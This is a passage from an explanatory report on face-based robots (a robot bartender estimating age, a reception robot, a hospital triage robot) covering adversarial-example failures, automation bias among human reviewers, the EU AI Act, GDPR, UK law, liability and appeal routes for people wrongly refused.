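The venue should decide beforehand what the robot will do if it can't judge many of its customers. If it lowers its threshold or serves them anyway, the attack has succeeded. It should stop selling alcohol and alert staff, who can clean the lens and serve from an ordinary bar in the meantime. The venue can also add an alarm for a sudden rise in abstentions at almost no cost. In this example the robot normally sends about one customer in five to a check, so 15 of the last 20 would point to a fault, an attack or a student party, and staff can tell which by looking at the bar.

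### When the reviewer defers to the machine

A human reviewer adds protection only if he sometimes disagrees with the robot. Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine's advice automation bias, and distinguish two errors. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when the attendant at the bar never looks at a boy with a green light. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction despite evidence against it, as when the attendant refuses a man of fifty because the light is red.

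Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that experts make these errors as well as beginners, and that training and instructions don't prevent them. They also found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention, as they do for bartenders in the evening. Much of this research comes from aviation and similar work, so it doesn't show how often bartenders make these errors. Even so, a supplier can't count "staff will check" as a safeguard without testing it.

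In the example, the second robot passes about 808 customers without a document, and on average fewer than one of them is a minor. The omission error is almost inevitable because no attendant will stay alert through that many green lights to catch such a rare case. It is more realistic to ask the attendant to watch for things visible from across the room, such as a tablet held up to the camera or a group in which one person orders for everyone.

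A reviewer who sees "estimated age 19" on the screen may well judge the customer to be nineteen. He should make his own judgement first and see the estimate afterwards, or not at all. The screen can simply show a request to check a document.

The operator can measure how readily an attendant defers to the robot by sending in adult volunteers and setting the robot to misjudge them. An attendant who follows the robot on 18 of 20 obvious mistakes is hardly reviewing its decisions. If ordinary records show that he agreed with the robot 400 times in a row, the robot may be excellent, but he has more likely stopped looking. The operator should also check what penalties the attendant faces for disagreeing with the robot. A cashier who risks a fine for a wrong sale but nothing for a wrong refusal has good reason to accept every refusal the robot makes.

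### Rules for the robot

The rules below are for the hotel bartender with a threshold of 25. They assume that it has passed its tests in that place with its current software. If it has not, it may not pour a drink based on an age estimate, and every customer must show a document.

| Situation | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| One face, a clear image, an estimate of 25 or more with little uncertainty, no alarm | Serves |
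| An estimate below 25, or a high one with much uncertainty | Asks for a document or a proof of age on the phone |
| No face, or a blurred image | Takes one more photograph, then asks for a document |
| Two faces | Asks the others to step back, and takes a new photograph |
| An alarm from the liveness test or attack detector | Asks for a document, without an accusation |
| A valid document that matches the customer | Serves, whatever the estimate was |
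| A rejected document, no document, or a customer who objects | Calls staff |
| A sudden run of abstentions | Stops selling alcohol and calls staff |
| A judgement about drunkenness, honesty or future behaviour | Leaves it to people entirely |

The fifth row can be this lenient because most alarms are false, and a minor still has no valid document showing that he is old enough to be served.

A delivery robot can't check a pedestrian's identity documents, so it needs a different order of steps. It should stop when any sensor detects someone or when a camera fails, and move again only when every working sensor shows a clear path. If it is still stopped after a minute, it should call an operator. An attacker can delay the robot with a poster of a pedestrian, but he could also do so by standing in front of it, and a late delivery does much less harm than injuring a pedestrian.

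The "calls staff" response works only when someone is available to answer. At other hours, the operator should set the hotel's robot bartender to sell alcohol only to customers who show a valid identity document that matches them, and soft drinks to everyone. The hotel will lose some sales at two in the morning. Even a sixty-year-old woman won't be able to buy whisky without her passport, so the robot should tell customers about the rule before they queue.

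## Legal duties and redress for people wrongly refused

The legal duties depend mostly on what the robot decides, and only a little on how its classifier works, so different duties may apply to different mistakes. Suppose a hotel's robot bartender refuses to serve a 34-year-old woman who has left her passport upstairs. A reception robot that matches faces fails to recognise an employee, and the door stays shut. A robot at a hospital entrance rates a man with chest pain as a routine visitor and puts him at the back of the queue.

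### Adversarial examples in Article 15

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems need an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", known in the Act as adversarial examples or model evasion. A maker therefore can't dismiss a sticker computed to fool the classifier as the customer's misconduct.

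Article 15 sets no maximum flip rate, so it is unclear whether a regulator would accept the seven flips among 20 people in the invented test record. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Official European standards should eventually help, because a maker that follows one is presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only one, on quality management, had been published by October 2026.

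Article 15 also covers people who aren't attacking the system. Paragraph 4 requires resilience to errors that arise when the system interacts with people, such as when a birthmark confuses the classifier. Paragraph 5 deals with outsiders who exploit the system's weaknesses, for example with a sticker computed to fool the classifier. A drawn moustache could fall under either paragraph, but the maker has to deal with it in both cases.

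### Which of the three robots is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, including sorting people by their biometric data into sensitive categories such as ethnic origin or health. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) puts age estimation outside this category, because age is not a sensitive characteristic under EU data protection law. One of its examples, a vending machine that sells tobacco, is very close to a robot bartender. On this reading, Article 15 doesn't protect the 34-year-old woman.

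That reading could change, because the guidelines are a draft and even the final version won't bind the courts. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

Extra functions can also affect whether a robot bartender is high-risk. One that watches customers' faces and posture for signs of aggression is probably an emotion recognition system, which is high-risk. A drunkenness check is harder to classify. The European Commission treats pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions, which suggests that drunkenness isn't an emotion either, but the check might count as inferring something about the customer's health. A buyer of a machine like AI Barmen, which reportedly checks sobriety as well as age, should therefore ask about the two checks separately.

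For the reception robot, the test for remote biometric identification, a high-risk category, is whether people take an active part in being identified. An employee who steps up to the camera to open the door takes an active part, so a robot used this way falls outside the category. A robot that scans everyone crossing the lobby and greets the employees by name probably falls within it. Putting up a sign wouldn't change this, because the European Commission says that merely informing people doesn't make them active participants.

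The hospital robot is the clearest case of a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. Annex III lists systems that triage emergency patients, and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare. The second category includes systems used on an authority's behalf, so it also applies when a private company runs the robot for the authority. A robot that only directs visitors to the X-ray department makes no such decisions.

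The European Commission rejects a supplier's argument that a nurse has the final word, since human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. Narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, such as sorting forms into fixed folders, are exempt, but a robot that recommends an outcome for a particular patient doesn't qualify. A supplier can't qualify by splitting the software into harmless-looking modules either, because the Commission assesses their combined effect.

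A system can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that a component qualifies if its purpose is safety or if its failure would endanger someone's health or safety. A delivery robot's pedestrian detector easily fits this description. An age estimator arguably does too, since alcohol harms minors, but this route also requires the product to undergo an independent conformity assessment.

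### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. This amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules for Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market, so a hospital that buys a robot in 2027 should write robustness requirements into the contract instead of relying on the Act.

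Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required operators to inform people when a system sorts them into categories by their biometric data. Age groups count as categories even though they aren't sensitive ones, so the hotel probably needs a notice at the bar telling customers that the robot bartender sorts them by age.

### The Machinery Regulation

A robot arm is also a machine, and the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets health and safety requirements for designing and building machinery. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work.

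Section 1.1.9 of the EU Machinery Regulation's safety requirements covers "protection against corruption". According to a summary by the certification company Nemko, connecting another device must not create a hazard, and the maker must protect control software from tampering. The machine must also collect evidence of interventions in its safety-critical software. These requirements help against someone who plugs in a laptop or replaces the camera feed, but a printed pattern in front of the lens doesn't involve connecting a device or changing the software.

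Section 1.2.1 fits adversarial examples better because it requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. It plausibly covers the printed card that made a robot arm close on a visitor's hand, but it does not cover a refused drink, because the refusal puts nobody in danger.

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists machinery as a special case under the Omnibus. A maker should therefore find out which of the two laws governs its robot's AI before planning around the 2028 date.

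### Face data and automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to all three robots today, whatever their class under the AI Act. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. An age estimator that identifies nobody is normally outside this rule, but the image is still personal data and the hotel needs a legal basis for using it. If the robot bartender stores faces to recognise people who try twice, Article 9 applies.

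To find out that a visitor isn't an employee, the reception robot has to compute an embedding of his face and compare it with the stored ones, even though he has never consented to that. It is safer to start the comparison only after someone presses a button to request it. Employees also need a real alternative, such as a badge, because consent means little if the only other choice is to stay outside.

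Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how EU rules on automated decisions apply when one company computes a score and another acts on it. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score about her. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the lender would lack the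 information needed to explain the score and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

A supplier that computes age estimates or triage scores on its own servers is in a similar position to SCHUFA. If an attendant refuses everyone who gets a red light, the decision may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. But the SCHUFA judgment helps a customer only if the decision affects her significantly enough.

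#### Is a refused drink significant?

A robot's wrongful refusal to serve someone a drink usually does not count as a decision with a significant effect under the GDPR. European data protection authorities consider whether a decision significantly affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its effect lasts, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. The GDPR's examples are automatic refusals of online credit and recruitment without human involvement. A 34-year-old woman who is wrongly refused a gin and tonic can fetch her passport or go to another bar.

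A man with a facial palsy whom the same chain's robots refuse every evening has a stronger case that the effect on him is significant. Each refusal is small, but together they exclude him, because of his face, from a service open to everyone else. A court could still look at each refusal separately, so he would be unwise to rest his whole claim on Article 22.

The effect on the employee at the door depends on what happens next. If a receptionist lets her in after two minutes, she has little to complain about, but if she loses a shift's pay, the effect is probably significant. For the man with chest pain, the effect is almost certainly significant.

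### The rules in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. A company may now make significant decisions automatically on any lawful basis except the new one for "recognised legitimate interests". It must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, which include biometric data used for identification. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, even if an attendant confirmed the robot's output without reviewing it.

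The UK test of whether a decision is significant is much the same as the EU's, so the woman of 34 is no better off. The man with the facial palsy may do better under the Equality Act 2010, which requires businesses in Great Britain to make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers and treats severe disfigurement as a disability. He doesn't have to show that refusing him a drink was a significant decision, but he still has to go to court, which few people will do over a refused drink.

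In England and Wales, the Licensing Act 2003 makes it an offence to sell alcohol to anyone under 18. A seller who believed the customer was an adult has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to check, which includes asking for convincing evidence of age, or if nobody could reasonably have suspected from the customer's appearance that the customer was under 18. A seller whose robot was fooled by an adversarial example would have difficulty relying on the second ground, because by definition the example wouldn't have misled a human observer, and anyone who had looked at the customer could have suspected that they were under 18.

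Licensed premises also need an age verification policy. Anyone who appears to the responsible person to be under 18, or under a higher age set by the policy, must show proof of age. The digital proof permitted since September counts, but an estimate from a face doesn't, so an age estimator such as MyCheckr can only help to choose whom to ask. The rule depends on a responsible person looking at customers, so it's unclear how an unstaffed bar could comply with only a camera. An operator should settle this with the licensing authority before installing the robot. Scotland and Northern Ireland have separate licensing laws.

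### Rite Aid and Pa Edrissa Manjang

In the two best-known cases of people harmed by commercial face recognition, the complaint was about ordinary errors and how the company handled them, and neither case involved an adversarial example.

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. According to the complaint of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, the system compared shoppers with tens of thousands of images, many of them blurred or badly lit, and sent alerts to employees' phones. It produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers, told them to leave, searched them or called the police. In one incident, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. The FTC said false matches were more likely in stores in mostly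 Black and Asian neighbourhoods, and that Rite Aid had neither tested the system's accuracy before using it nor monitored its errors afterwards.

Rite Aid disputed the allegations about what it called a pilot programme. In the December 2023 settlement, it accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance and had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. The people it had wrongly accused received no compensation under the settlement.

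Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in England, began working for Uber Eats in 2019. Uber checked his identity using selfies he submitted through the app, and in 2021 it removed him from the platform, citing continued mismatches. He had asked for a human to review his pictures. He brought a discrimination claim with support from the Equality and Human Rights Commission and a drivers' union, and Uber failed to have the claim struck out. In March 2024 he accepted a financial settlement. Uber maintained that its checks included human review, and the tribunal never ruled on whether the software had discriminated against him.

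Under the Commission's draft guidelines, cameras like Rite Aid's would be high-risk because shoppers took no active part. A selfie check like Uber's would count as verification, which the AI Act excludes from that category on the grounds that it is likely to have only a minor impact on people's rights, yet Manjang lost his work over such a check. If the check also decides about someone's job, the Act's separate category for employment may apply. An employee shut out by a reception robot could be in Manjang's position, so the robot's owner shouldn't take "not high-risk" to mean that errors are harmless.

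### Who answers for an error

| Who | Errors they may answer for | Possible basis in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | An arm that hits a hand, a delivery robot that doesn't stop | Product liability, machinery law |
| Model supplier | A defective detector inside the robot, a score that others rely on | Product liability for components, GDPR, its contract with the maker |
| Operator | A wrong refusal, a sale to a minor, unlawful use of face data | Equality law, licensing law, GDPR |

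The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If a defect and an outsider's act, such as an adversarial attack, together cause the injury, the maker's liability to the victim stays the same. This would help a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot that failed to detect him because of his patterned shirt. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the humiliation of a wrongful refusal.

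A customer who is refused will usually seek redress from the operator, which chose the threshold and decided whether staff would be present. If a bar adds the question "Will this customer cause trouble?" to a vision-language model supplied for taking orders, it may become, without realising it, the legal provider of a high-risk system, with the duties that normally fall on the model's maker.

### Records without a store of faces

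After a wrong decision, someone has to find out whether the cause was an attack, a fault or an ordinary error. A log without images can sometimes be enough to tell. For example, if a sudden run of document checks ends when an employee wipes the lens, something was on the lens. The log needs only the time, the software versions, the threshold, the estimate, any alarms, and what the robot did.

The same log contains almost no evidence of a sticker on one boy's cheek, which only the image would show. But the GDPR requires operators to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it, and many customers accept an age check because it deletes their picture at once. Operators would find it hard to justify keeping every picture for a year in case of a dispute. Keeping embeddings instead doesn't solve the problem, since an embedding made for recognition is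 itself biometric data and won't show the sticker.

A reasonable compromise is to hold the image for a short time, say 30 minutes, and then delete it unless someone objects or an alarm goes off. A customer who objects can ask the operator to keep the image for a legal claim, which the GDPR allows. The operator should store it separately, with a deletion date and a list of who may open it. This works for refusals, but nobody reports a false pass, so most successful attacks will leave no image. The operator has to find the weaknesses these attacks exploit through testing.

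The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and operators generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. This duty does not in itself permit them to keep images of everyone's face.

### An appeal at the robot

A web form is useless to someone who wants a drink now, and dangerous for someone with chest pain. The hotel robot should tell the 34-year-old woman that it couldn't confirm her age from her face, without announcing that she looks like a minor, and show her other ways to prove her age. If she has no document, one button should call a person who is allowed to overrule the robot. She shouldn't need another face scan to appeal, and the button has to work for someone who uses a wheelchair or can't read the screen.

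A hotel robot should also give each person it refuses a case number. If the log contains only times and estimates, the operator may not be able to tell which entry is theirs, and the number lets them ask for that entry without giving their name. They can also use the number to have the picture kept, get an explanation, and complain to the data protection authority if the hotel doesn't answer.

A successful appeal should change how the person is treated next time. The bar could give the card suggested earlier to a customer whom the robot keeps misjudging. At the reception desk, a colleague can check the employee's badge and open the door at once, then find out whether the stored photograph is out of date. Hospital patients shouldn't have to know that a robot has ranked them before they can challenge the ranking. A nurse should see anyone who says they are getting worse, whatever the robot's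 score, and look into any error after treating them.
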